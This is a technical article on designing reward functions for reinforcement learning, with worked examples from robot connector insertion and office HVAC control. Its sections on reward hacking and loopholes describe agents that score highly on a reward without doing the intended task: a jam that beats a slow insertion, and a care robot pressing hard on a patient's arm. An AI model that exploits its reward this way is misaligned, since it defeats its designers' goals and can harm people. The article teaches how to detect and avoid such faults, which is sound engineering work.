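# Reward design for factory robots and HVAC controllers: stating the goal correctly and making it learnable

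## What a reward signal is and what the designer wants from it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the program receives after each action. An engineer writes the reward function, the rule that produces this number, and the program has no other description of its task. Writing this rule is called reward design. It can go wrong if the rule describes the wrong task, or the right task in a form the program cannot learn from.

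Both problems occur in factories and buildings, where engineers have begun to use reinforcement learning to control robot arms and heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) systems.

### The connector and the office

In *SHaRe-RL*, Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) trained a small robot arm to plug industrial connectors together. The parts fit with a clearance of only 0.2 to 0.4 mm and snap into place. The arm takes ten actions a second and has nine seconds per attempt, which allows at most 90 actions. Each attempt starts from a different position, with random errors of several millimetres and several degrees, plus a fixed offset of 2 cm that imitates bad calibration. The learning program receives a camera image from the wrist, the arm's recent positions and speeds, and the forces on the wrist. It controls two sideways speeds and one rotation.

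Most of this job needs no learning. Scripted motions handle the approach, the coarse alignment, the steps after contact and the return to the start. Each motion holds a fixed force or speed along each axis until a sensor condition stops it. The team used learning only for fine alignment, which is harder to script because the part's position varies from one attempt to the next.

The second example, from *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024), is a simulated office of 463.6 m² divided into five zones. Every 15 minutes, or 35,040 times a year, the controller chooses two temperature setpoints for the whole building. The heating runs below the first, which can be 15 to 22.5 °C, and the cooling runs above the second, which can be 22.5 to 30 °C. The controller observes 20 variables, including the weather, the indoor temperature, the number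 of people present and the power demand. Researchers train such controllers in simulation because learning in a real building is slow. The same study cites 20 to 50 days of training before a controller becomes acceptable.

Ordinary building controls don't use a reward signal. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below a setpoint, and a schedule changes the setpoint by the clock. A PID loop (proportional, integral, derivative) sets a valve or fan from the current temperature error, the error accumulated over time and the error's rate of change. A set of rules, or a model predictive controller that plans ahead with a model of the building, supervises these loops. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement that heats to 21 °C from 7 am to 10 pm and to about 16 °C at night.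 It also describes four roles for a learner, which can tune the PID loops, replace them, work alongside a predictive controller, or choose setpoints for the loops to follow. The office controller does the last of these, so it never moves a valve itself.

Unlike a thermostat, which needs only a target temperature, a learning HVAC controller needs a reward, a single number that accounts for both comfort and energy use. The designer has to decide how much a cold room should count against a kilowatt-hour.

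### From reward to return

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it acts on. The state is the environment's condition at a given step. The agent usually observes only part of the state. For example, a wrist camera shows the socket but not the friction inside it. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network, which training adjusts.

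An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one insertion attempt or one simulated year. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay; with γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. Training adjusts the policy towards the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over random factors such as the starting position or the weather.

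Many algorithms do this using a value function, which estimates the return still to come from a given state. When a robot holds a connector in perfect alignment above its socket, it may have earned no reward yet, but the state's value is high because success is close. These estimates let a reward at the end of an attempt influence choices at the beginning. The agent learns them from experience, so it must sometimes explore by trying actions that it does not currently rate best. The simplest form of exploration is to take a random action with a small fixed probability.

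*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of learning on real robots, classifies rewards as sparse or dense. A sparse, or success-only, reward changes only when the agent completes the task. A dense reward varies from step to step, for example with the distance to the goal.

Reward design rests on the reward hypothesis, the assumption that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number. The assumption has worked well in practice, but no theorem guarantees it for every task an engineer might want. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares reward functions with alternatives such as temporal logic and multi-objective learning. These formalisms differ in which tasks they can express.

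### Discounting and termination belong to the task

Changing γ or the length of an episode can make a different policy the best one, even if the reward function stays the same, so they are not just algorithm settings to adjust until training runs smoothly.

Suppose the arm gets a reward of 1 when the connector is in, and the attempt ends there. One policy always succeeds but takes 80 steps. Another succeeds at step 20 in 60% of attempts and fails in the rest. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the reliable policy has an expected return of 0.99⁷⁹, about 0.45. The faster one has an expected return of 0.6 × 0.99¹⁹, about 0.50, so training favours the less reliable policy.

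*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the general result. If all episodes have the same fixed length and the reward comes at the end, discounting multiplies every policy's success probability by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. If episodes can end early, discounting favours early success. Setting γ = 1 makes the success probability the objective again. An engineer may well want to encourage speed, but should then choose deliberately how much reliability to trade for it.

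The same γ also covers a different length of time when the step length changes. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. Those 100 steps take ten seconds for the arm, which is longer than a whole attempt, and 25 hours for the office. HVAC studies vary widely in step length and episode length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) uses 30-minute steps and an episode that runs from 15 November to 15 March. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026), on a simulated office building in California, uses 5-minute steps and one-day episodes of 288 steps. If a learner treats midnight as the end of the task, heat stored in the walls for the next morning adds nothing to its return.

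Termination matters most when every step carries the same reward. Suppose the arm gets −1 per step until the attempt ends, and that exceeding a safety limit on contact force also ends the attempt. Without discounting, a clean insertion after 35 steps returns −35, while ramming the housing after three steps returns −3. The engineer meant the per-step penalty to encourage speed, but it gives the collision a higher return than the successful insertion.

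The designer can fix this by assigning a value to the bad ending. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) shows that, for a constant reward c in a deterministic environment, a longer episode has a higher discounted return when the terminal state's value is below c/(1 − γ), and a lower one when it is above. With c = −1, γ = 0.99 and no time limit, this threshold is −100. An arm that has not yet learned to insert the connector would then do best to trip the force limit immediately, unless the penalty for tripping it exceeds 100.

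Knox's lecture on reward design, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, explains that adding the same number to every reward cannot change which policies are best if all episodes have the same length, as the simulated years do. It can change which are best if the agent's behaviour determines when the episode ends, as it does with the connector.

*Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) includes discounting and termination in the definition of the task. In its example, a simulated taxi receives a reward of −1 per step, except for successful pickups and drop-offs. Three discounting rules produced three different routes with the same reward, though at least one of the differences came from numerical imprecision.

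### What the designer wants, measures and rewards

The plant manager wants connectors that hold, undamaged parts and a short cycle time. Stranghöner and colleagues judged a trained arm by its success rate and cycle time over 20 attempts without human help. A measure like these, which the designer uses to judge the finished policy, is called its fitness. The reward in the main experiments was instead the output of an image-based success detector that the team had trained on 20 positive and 20 negative demonstrations. A detector can misclassify a nearly seated connector as seated, and a success rate does not measure damage such as a scratched housing.

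The office has the same layers. Its owner wants comfortable occupants and low energy bills, and might judge a controller by a year's energy use and the hours spent outside an agreed temperature range. The reward is a penalty, calculated every 15 minutes from power use and temperature.

Some of the difference between what a designer wants and what the reward measures comes from the designer's beliefs about how to reach the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) argues that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. It gives a simple example in which even slight mixing leads to very poor performance on the true goal. A bonus for lowering the connector, for instance, rewards a step that usually helps but that nobody wants for its own sake.

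One could conclude that the agent should simply train on the fitness. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed why that can be a mistake. Their starting point was evolution, which selects animals for reproductive success but equips them with rewards for nearer things, such as food. They turned the choice of a reward into a search problem, which later authors call the reward design problem. In notation adapted to engineering it reads:

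R⋆ = arg max over R ∈ 𝓡 of E[ F(L(M, R)) ]

𝓡 is the set of reward functions the designer is willing to consider, and R is one of them. M is an environment drawn from those the agent must handle. These may differ, for example, in starting position or year of weather. L is the learner, including its settings and training budget, and L(M, R) is the policy it produces by training on R in M. F is the fitness, E averages it over environments and randomness in training, and "arg max" picks the reward function with the highest average.

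Singh and colleagues applied F to the agent's whole history, including mistakes made during learning. This suits an arm that learns on real hardware and can break things in the process. Recent systems in which a language model writes the reward code mostly score the trained policy, as *MLREF* (2026) does in its definition. *RDA* (2026) scores the policy against a text or video instruction. *Eureka* (2023) adds that the designer may be able to consult F only by evaluating policies, in which case finding out how good a reward is requires training a policy on it and testing that policy.

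The best reward can change with the learner even when the fitness does not, because L is part of the formula. In their first experiment, Singh and colleagues put an agent in a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and many of them beat the best reward that depended on hunger alone. All of those gave the agent a small extra penalty for being thirsty, and 0.04 per step worked best. With much stronger incentives against thirst, the agent drank plenty and ate too little.

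With unlimited experience, the agent could have learned from a reward for food alone that drinking water was worthwhile. Its lifetime was too short for that, and a small penalty for thirst helped it learn this in time. In a second experiment, food was kept in closed boxes, and in one condition no food was available for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward in that condition made opening boxes rewarding in itself, so the agent already knew how to open them when the food arrived. An agent trained on fitness alone had to start learning the skill then.

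Sorg's (2011) dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, supervised by two of the same researchers, includes this condition in its subtitle, which refers to effective reward for "bounded agents", those with limited time, computation or information. Knox reports that, in the food-and-water grid, rewards that do best with one algorithm, group of settings and set of tasks can be suboptimal with others. An engineer who tunes a reward for one algorithm may have to start again after switching to another.

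### Correct rewards and learnable rewards

A reward is correct if the policy that maximizes it is one the designer wants and if it ranks other outcomes as the designer would. This definition follows Knox, who calls such rewards aligned. It doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, so a designer can check a reward on paper by comparing the returns of different outcomes.

A reward is learnable if a given algorithm reaches a good policy by training on it in a given environment and within a given budget. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) starts from the fact that many reward functions have the same optimal behaviour, but some lead to much faster learning. Two equally correct rewards can therefore differ greatly in learnability.

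The reward design problem is to find the reward that gives the fittest policy with the learner at hand. The best reward by this standard can still rank some outcomes wrongly, and a stronger learner or a longer training run may then find the outcomes that the reward overrates. Scoring high on the reward without doing what the designer intended is called reward hacking.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the designer's choice as a trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly aligned and rewards that are well aligned but hard to optimise. In practice, some rewards are both well aligned and easy to optimise, and others are neither.

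| | Learnable | Not learnable |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Stranghöner and colleagues rewarded the arm only for success, added demonstrations and live corrections, and reached 100% success. | With the same success-only reward, a different algorithm and no human help, the arm reached 5%. |
| **Incorrect** | In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated care robot learned to scratch an itch and scored well, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kN. | A reward for vertical distance alone ignores sideways and angular error. The arm that trained on it reached 5%. |

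Random motion also succeeded in 5% of attempts, so neither of the arms in the right-hand column had learned anything useful. The success-only reward counts as correct here if the detector is right. The vertical-distance reward is incorrect because it gives a connector jammed crookedly against the rim a better score than one held in line with the socket a centimetre higher. The 5% success rate with this reward is weaker evidence about learnability than it looks, because that arm also lacked the scripted motions and had more directions of movement to control.

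## Writing the goal as a reward and checking that it is correct

An engineer can check whether a reward is correct before training anything, using a list of outcomes and some arithmetic:

1. List the ways an episode can turn out, including the bad ones and the option of doing nothing.
2. Rank them as the designer would, without looking at any reward.
3. Write the reward function, along with the discount factor and the conditions that end an episode.
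4. Compute the return of each outcome by hand.
5. Compare the two rankings.

If a reward ranks two outcomes in the wrong order, it is faulty, whatever algorithm later trains on it. In a lecture, Knox rates searching for such pairs as the most powerful way to find a misaligned reward. The rankings should also include gambles, such as a policy that succeeds nine times in ten and damages a part the tenth time, because training maximises the average reward over outcomes.

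### The connector with a penalty for every step

Comparing four outcomes is enough to expose the main faults in a reward for the connector. The designer prefers a fast insertion to a slow one, and either to an attempt that times out after 90 steps. A jam that trips the force limit is the worst outcome because it can damage the part.

| Outcome | Designer's rank | −1 per step | −1 per step, −100 at the force limit | +1 on success, γ = 1 |
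|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted at step 35 | 1 | −35 | −35 | 1 |
| Inserted at step 45 | 2 | −45 | −45 | 1 |
| Out of time at step 90 | 3 | −90 | −90 | 0 |
| Jammed at step 5 | 4 | −5 | −105 | 0 |

With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, an episode that ends in a jam at step 5 has a return of −5, and one that ends in a successful insertion at step 35 has a return of −35. Jamming is the worst outcome but gets the highest return because it ends the penalties soonest.

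The designer can fix this by continuing to give a reward of −1 for each step that remains after a jam. Every failed attempt then returns −90, so the arm gains nothing by jamming early, but a damaged part counts the same as a harmless timeout. Alternatively, the designer can add a penalty when the arm trips the force limit. A jam can happen as early as the first step, so the penalty must exceed 89 for every jam to score lower than a timeout. A penalty of 100 is enough, and the returns in the fourth column of the table match the designer's ranking.

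Gambles show that 100 is still far too small. Suppose a reckless policy either inserts at step 35 or jams at step 5, and compare it with an arm that never touches the socket and always returns −90. The two have the same expected return when the reckless policy succeeds with probability p:

−90 = p × (−35) + (1 − p) × (−105)

This gives p = 15/70, or about 21%. A policy that jams in three attempts out of four therefore earns more reward on average than one that does nothing. If the designer would rather leave the connector out than accept more than one jam per hundred attempts, the same equation gives a required penalty of 5,530.

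Each step lasts a tenth of a second and carries a penalty of 1, so a penalty of 5,530 for a jam equals the penalty for about nine minutes of operation. An engineer can also calculate the jam penalty from the delay. If clearing a jam stops the line for four minutes, and nothing else about the jam matters, the penalty should be 2,400.

Large penalties can also fail because some learning code cuts every reward to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, a problem Knox lists under "clipping". The penalty of 5,530 would then become −1, and the jam at step 5 would again give a return of −5. The engineer should compute returns from the rewards that reach the learning algorithm.

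### The connector with a reward for success

A reward of +1 for success and 0 otherwise avoids the original fault, since no failure can outscore an insertion. Without discounting, however, fast and slow insertions score the same, as do timeouts and jams. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, call an objective underspecified if unintended behaviour is also optimal under it. This reward is underspecified by that definition, because an arm that takes 89 steps every time scores as well as one that takes 35. A negative reward for tripping the force limit makes jams score lower than timeouts, and discounting makes fast insertions score higher than slow ones, although it reduces reliability, as described earlier.

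With γ = 0.99, a success after 45 steps is worth 0.99⁴⁵, or 0.636, and one after 35 steps is worth 0.703. The ratio between them is 0.904, so a policy that always succeeds in 45 steps has the same expected return as one that finishes a second sooner, in 35 steps, but succeeds in only 90.4% of attempts.

Whether a factory would accept this trade depends on the consequences of a failure. If a failed attempt only uses up its nine seconds before the arm tries again, the trade is roughly fair, because the faster policy needs about 4.45 seconds per connector on average and the slower one 4.5, ignoring the time to return to the start. If each failure needs a minute of an operator's time, the failures add an average of 5.7 seconds per attempt to save one second. The trade is even worse if failures also destroy parts. Engineers usually choose γ = 0.99 because it helps training, and the value does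 not reflect any of these consequences.

The designer can instead state the trade-off between speed and success directly. Suppose the plant manager would give up one success in a thousand to save a second, and the controller takes ten steps per second. With γ = 1 and a reward of +1 for success, a penalty of 0.0001 per step expresses this preference exactly, although the force limit still needs its own penalty. If the algorithm needs discounting, the designer can use a γ closer to 1. At γ = 0.999, saving ten steps is worth about one extra failure in a hundred attempts.

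### Eight checks from autonomous driving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied this kind of arithmetic to published work. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars and examined ten of them closely, mostly with help from the papers' authors. They proposed eight sanity checks for rewards. Failing any of the first four means the reward is faulty, and failing any of the last four is a warning.

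The first check is for unsafe reward shaping, meaning rewards that guide behaviour and may change which policy is best. The rule is to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." Thirteen of the 19 papers broke it, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. A lane-change penalty also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Of the ten papers examined closely, eight broke the rule, and none of those eight explicitly separated the guiding rewards from the true ones.

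Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable when a reward mixes means with ends. The agent cannot visit the highly rewarded states often, and it can frequently visit other states that are valuable but earn well below the average reward. Connector insertion seems to have both properties. The part snaps in once per attempt, while the arm can hover above the socket, well aligned and earning nothing, for the whole attempt. Even a small bonus for hovering could therefore cause problems.

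The second check compares preference orderings. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten papers included enough information to compute both returns, and seven of the nine rewards gave the crashing car the higher return. Often, the reward earned before the crash outweighs the penalty. If a car earns +1 for each of four stretches of progress and −1 for the crash, its return is +3, and the parked car's is 0. One published reward added up to +1 per step for speed and subtracted 10 for a collision, so ten steps at 80 km/h were enough to offset a crash.

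The third check finds the indifference point, the probability of success at which a gamble has the same return as playing safe. If A is the failed gamble, B the safe option and C the successful gamble, with returns G(A) < G(B) < G(C), then

p = (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A))

A reward that gives 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing ranks the three outcomes correctly. But driving and staying parked have equal expected reward when the probability of arriving is p = 50/60, so the reward favours driving even when almost one trip in six ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues make such numbers easier to judge by converting them into distance per collision. At this p, the car completes p/(1 − p) = 5 trips for every crash, and the crashed trip counts as half the route, so the reward favours driving if the car covers more than 5.5 route lengths per collision.

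None of the nine rewards required driving more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even under the strictest reward, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the estimate for those teenagers would be acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards do not apply, but that does not explain the results for the other eight.

A practical objection to requiring realistic penalties is that an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn that not moving is its best option, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a better policy, or begin training with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. This seems right for the connector too. A penalty of 5,530 may keep an untrained arm away from the socket, but that is a reason to change the training, not the final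 penalty for a jam.

The fourth check is for reward hacking, which Knox and colleagues call learnable loopholes. For example, an agent rewarded for progress may drive in circles. The designer takes an observed episode, edits out the bad behaviour, and computes the returns of the original and edited versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably contains a loophole. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already removed them by tuning the rewards.

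The fifth check is whether the reward leaves out something that matters, such as passenger comfort. The sixth is whether it counts the same thing twice, as when a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both include damage to the car.

The seventh is a warning about trial-and-error design, in which the designer trains an agent, watches it and adjusts the reward until the behaviour looks right. The researchers behind eight papers described how they had chosen their rewards, and all had worked this way. The section on training, inspecting and revising the reward covers the dangers of this method.

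The eighth check is whether the designer has written down the whole problem: the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a step. Only one of the ten papers did so thoroughly. For the connector, leaving out any of these would make the calculations above impossible.

Knox and colleagues also tried to write parts of a driving reward themselves, and found that even progress is hard to score. If reward is proportional to distance covered, a car that always stops halfway has the same expected return as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. Rewarding insertion depth has the same flaw, because an arm that always leaves the connector half inserted would score as well as one that seats it fully half the time, even though only the second arm produces usable assemblies.

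They suggest combining the parts of a reward by expressing each one in money. Even safety can be priced this way, since the US Department of Transportation officially valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Factories and building owners can do this more easily than car makers because they already have prices for scrap, downtime and electricity, although comfort is harder to price.

All eight checks also apply to robots and buildings. The table gives examples of the first six. The last two concern working practice and apply unchanged.

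| Check | Connector | Office |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A bonus for lowering the part, even when it is crooked | A bonus for staying near the old setpoint schedule |
| Preference ordering | A jam against a timeout | A normal winter against one with the heating off |
| Indifference point | Jams per hundred attempts that equal never touching the socket | Energy saved that equals an hour of discomfort |
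| Loophole | A half-seated part held at an angle that fools the success detector | A hot zone and a cold zone with a comfortable average |
| Missing attribute | Scratches on the housing | Humidity, or wear from frequent switching |
| Redundant attribute | A contact-force penalty and a force-limit penalty that both charge for a jam | Energy use and energy cost |

The indifference point changes most in the move to buildings. An office controller's decisions rarely risk disaster for a chance of success, so the useful number is an exchange rate between energy and comfort, which both vary every day. The section on combining energy and comfort contains the calculation.

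### How far the comparison can be trusted

A designer with many outcomes needs a way to summarise the agreement between two rankings. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is based on a standard statistic for comparing rankings. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement:

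σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

The four connector outcomes form six pairs. The plain per-step penalty ranks three pairs correctly and three incorrectly, so it scores 0. The undiscounted success reward ranks four correctly and ties two, so it scores 0.82. The per-step penalty with an extra penalty of 100 for tripping the force limit scores a perfect 1, even though it penalizes jams too lightly, because the score covers only the outcomes on the list. Adding a gamble with a 30% chance of insertion at step 35 and a 70% chance of a jam at step 5 reveals the fault. This reward gives the gamble −84, wrongly ranking it above the timeout at −90, and the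 score falls to 0.8.

Two small studies tested whether the score helps designers. In the first, 11 practitioners chose between finished reward functions for the food-and-water grid that Singh and colleagues had used. With access to the score, they picked a reward that trained good policies 41% more often. In the second, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Everyone saw an expert's preferences on 15 pairs of landings and the return of each landing under their own current weights. Six also saw the score.

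The lander touched down on the pad in 63% of test runs with rewards from people who saw the score, and in 20% with rewards from people who didn't. The groups had only five and six people, so the size of that difference is very uncertain. The 20% result is still a useful warning, because those five participants had all the information that a comparison by hand provides, and it wasn't enough to set eight interacting weights well. The people who saw the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, which led Muslimani and colleagues to develop a method that learns a reward directly from the preferences.

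If a neural network computes the reward from camera images, as the connector's success detector does, nobody can work out the returns on paper. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a check that uses recorded attempts. The engineer collects one set of runs from the untrained or partly trained policy, labels each run's outcome and scores it with the candidate reward. The engineer then compares the average reward for one type of failure, such as handling the wrong object, with the averages for successes and for all runs.

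In nine studies, the check correctly identified whether training on the learned reward produced more wrong-object runs than training on the true reward. Seven of the nine predictions were made before training. A person can label the runs by watching one set of videos, so the check is practical on a real robot arm. However, it can only catch failures that the initial policy already produces.

### Goals that a simple reward cannot express

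Sometimes no reward of the chosen form can make the rankings agree. Most algorithms assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

Suppose a building has two identical pumps, A and B, and its engineer wants them to share the work. Whichever pump runs by day should rest at night. The controller observes only whether it is day or night, and the reward depends only on that and on the pump it chooses. Call the rewards D_A and D_B by day, and N_A and N_B at night. Over one day and night, the four possible policies return:

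- A by day, B at night: D_A + γN_B
- B by day, A at night: D_B + γN_A
- A all the time: D_A + γN_A
- B all the time: D_B + γN_B

The first two returns have the same sum as the last two, so the two acceptable policies cannot both score higher than the two unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the engineer picks.

This is an engineering version of an example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

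Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It computes how often each acceptable policy visits each state, and does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action. It then searches for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same return and every neighbouring policy a lower one. The method needs a finite environment with known dynamics, so it can't be used for a camera-guided arm. They also proved that even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them, so a reward that is correct for one building may need checking again in the next.

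Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They start from the designer's preferences over histories, and over gambles between histories, and require five conditions:

- **Completeness:** the designer can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
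- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** for any three ranked options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Knox's indifference point relies on this.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which is that step's discount factor.

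The first four are the classical axioms of expected utility. They guarantee that a numerical score for whole histories exists, but computing it may require remembering everything that has happened. The fifth allows the score to be split into a reward for each step. A suitable Markov reward exists if and only if all five hold, provided that the discount factor may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues also provide a version of the theorem for the proof checker Lean.

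The pump task breaks the fifth condition. At night, the engineer prefers whichever of pumps A and B did not run during the day. The earlier step therefore reverses the preference, and no factor between 0 and 1 can do that.

Limits on averages cause a different problem, which matters for buildings. Suppose an owner wants the lowest energy use that keeps average discomfort under 50 hours a year. Plan A uses 100 MWh with 60 hours of discomfort, and plan B uses 120 MWh with 40 hours. The owner prefers B because only B meets the limit. Now suppose each plan is mixed with plan C, which uses 130 MWh with 30 hours, by tossing a coin to choose between them. Mixing A with C averages 115 MWh and 45 hours, and mixing B with C averages 125 MWh and 35 hours. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the owner now prefers the one with A. This reversal violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues use a similar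 example to show that such constrained goals do not always fit a single reward.

Completeness can also fail if a designer has no view on how two values compare. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts that a reward can express every goal must reject the idea that some goals are incomparable or incommensurable. An engineer who sets a weight for comfort against energy puts a number on that comparison, even if the owner would have declined to.

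### Adding memory to the state

When a goal depends on the past, the usual remedy is to add the relevant part of the past to the state. In the pump example, the controller can observe which pump ran in the previous half-day, and the reward can be +1 for each changeover. The reward is then Markov again, and both ways of alternating are optimal.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) provides a systematic way to write a goal as a reward. A reward machine is a small diagram made up of a set of stages, a starting stage, a set of final stages, a rule that picks the next stage when certain events occur, and a rule that sets the reward in each stage. A separate function detects these events in the environment.

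In one example, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without breaking any decorations. In the first stage, reaching the office gives no reward. Picking up the coffee starts the second stage, in which reaching the office gives a reward of 1. Breaking a decoration ends the episode with no reward.

A factory might want the arm to tug on each connector after it snaps in. A photograph of a connector that has passed the tug test looks the same as one of a connector that nobody has tested, so a reward based on the current image cannot distinguish them. A reward machine can do so with two stages:

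1. **Waiting for the snap.** The reward is 0. A snap moves the machine to the second stage.
2. **Waiting for the tug.** If the connector holds, the reward is 1 and the attempt ends. If it comes out, the machine returns to the first stage.

In either stage, tripping the force limit ends the attempt with a penalty.

The policy has to observe the machine's current stage along with the camera image. Otherwise, two identical images might call for different actions, and the policy would have no way to distinguish them. The stages can also help the agent learn by breaking the task into parts.

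A reward machine has a finite number of stages, which limits what it can track. It can enforce a maximum of six compressor starts a day, because counting that far takes only a few stages, but it cannot base a reward on an unlimited count. A designer who finds state machines awkward can write the task in a formal logic instead. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) is a tutorial introduction to this approach.

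Memory also helps with some goals that involve risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. If the designer penalises variation in the total strongly enough, the agent should always choose the opposite of what it received, which it can do only if the state records the first result. Adding memory does not help the owner with a limit on average discomfort, because those preferences violate independence, not the condition on time.

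### A written reward as evidence about the goal

Checks on a reward cover only the outcomes its designer thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as a definition of it. This evidence is good for the situations the designer had in mind and weak elsewhere.

In their example, a robot has to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. Its designer tests the reward on maps with only those kinds of terrain. The robot then meets lava, which the reward does not deliberately penalise. A robot that maximises the written reward drives straight through. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on all the test maps, so the designer's choice between the two rewards doesn't show which one the designer meant.

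The method turns this reasoning into a probability calculation. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the expected true return of an agent that follows the written reward in the test environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one. Candidate rewards gain equal support if they score the written reward's behaviour on the test maps equally highly relative to the alternatives there. The robot plans cautiously across the likely candidates, so it avoids terrain to which they assign different values.

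Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids. In one test, two sensor readings that had always agreed during design disagreed on some squares, with one indicating the target and the other indicating grass. A robot that took the written reward literally went to those squares, while the cautious robot went to a target on which both readings agreed. The method generally did substantially better than literal use of the reward.

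Similarly, an engineer who develops an office ventilation reward using data from years of clean outdoor air may include no penalty for drawing in smoke. During a wildfire, a controller that follows the reward literally could open the dampers to save on cooling. A controller built on inverse reward design would treat the penalty for smoke as unknown rather than zero, and would keep the dampers closed or ask an operator.

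The full calculation is hard to apply at this scale. It needs a set of candidate rewards, an assumed value of β and a lot of planning, because it compares each candidate with the alternatives the designer could have written. A controller that avoids everything unfamiliar will also miss some savings. A simpler approach is to record the conditions under which the designer checked the reward, such as connector types, starting errors and weather, and return control to the scripted motions or the building's old rules when conditions fall outside that record.

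Inverse reward design also assumes that the designer understood the test environment. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) deals with designers who are wrong about how the environment works, and defines a reward as misspecified if the resulting policy fails to meet the user's expectations. In one example, a person has confused what certain buttons do, so no reward would both produce the outcome they want and look correct to them.

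## Why a correct reward can be hard to learn from

A learning algorithm improves a policy by comparing how well different actions turned out. If every attempt earns the same return, the algorithm can't tell which actions were better, even when the reward describes the task perfectly.

Suppose the connector arm gets +1 for success and 0 otherwise, and its first ten attempts all run out of time. Many algorithms adjust the policy with a policy gradient, which makes the actions of an attempt more likely if it went better than usual and less likely if it went worse:

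change in θ ∝ (G − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy network, G is the return of the attempt, and b is a baseline, such as the average return of recent attempts. The sum gives the direction to change θ to make the attempt's actions more likely. After ten timeouts G and b are both 0, so the policy doesn't change. A minimum-time reward, which gives −1 at every step until the arm reaches the goal, has the same problem. Every timeout returns −90, so the average is also −90 and G − b is again 0.

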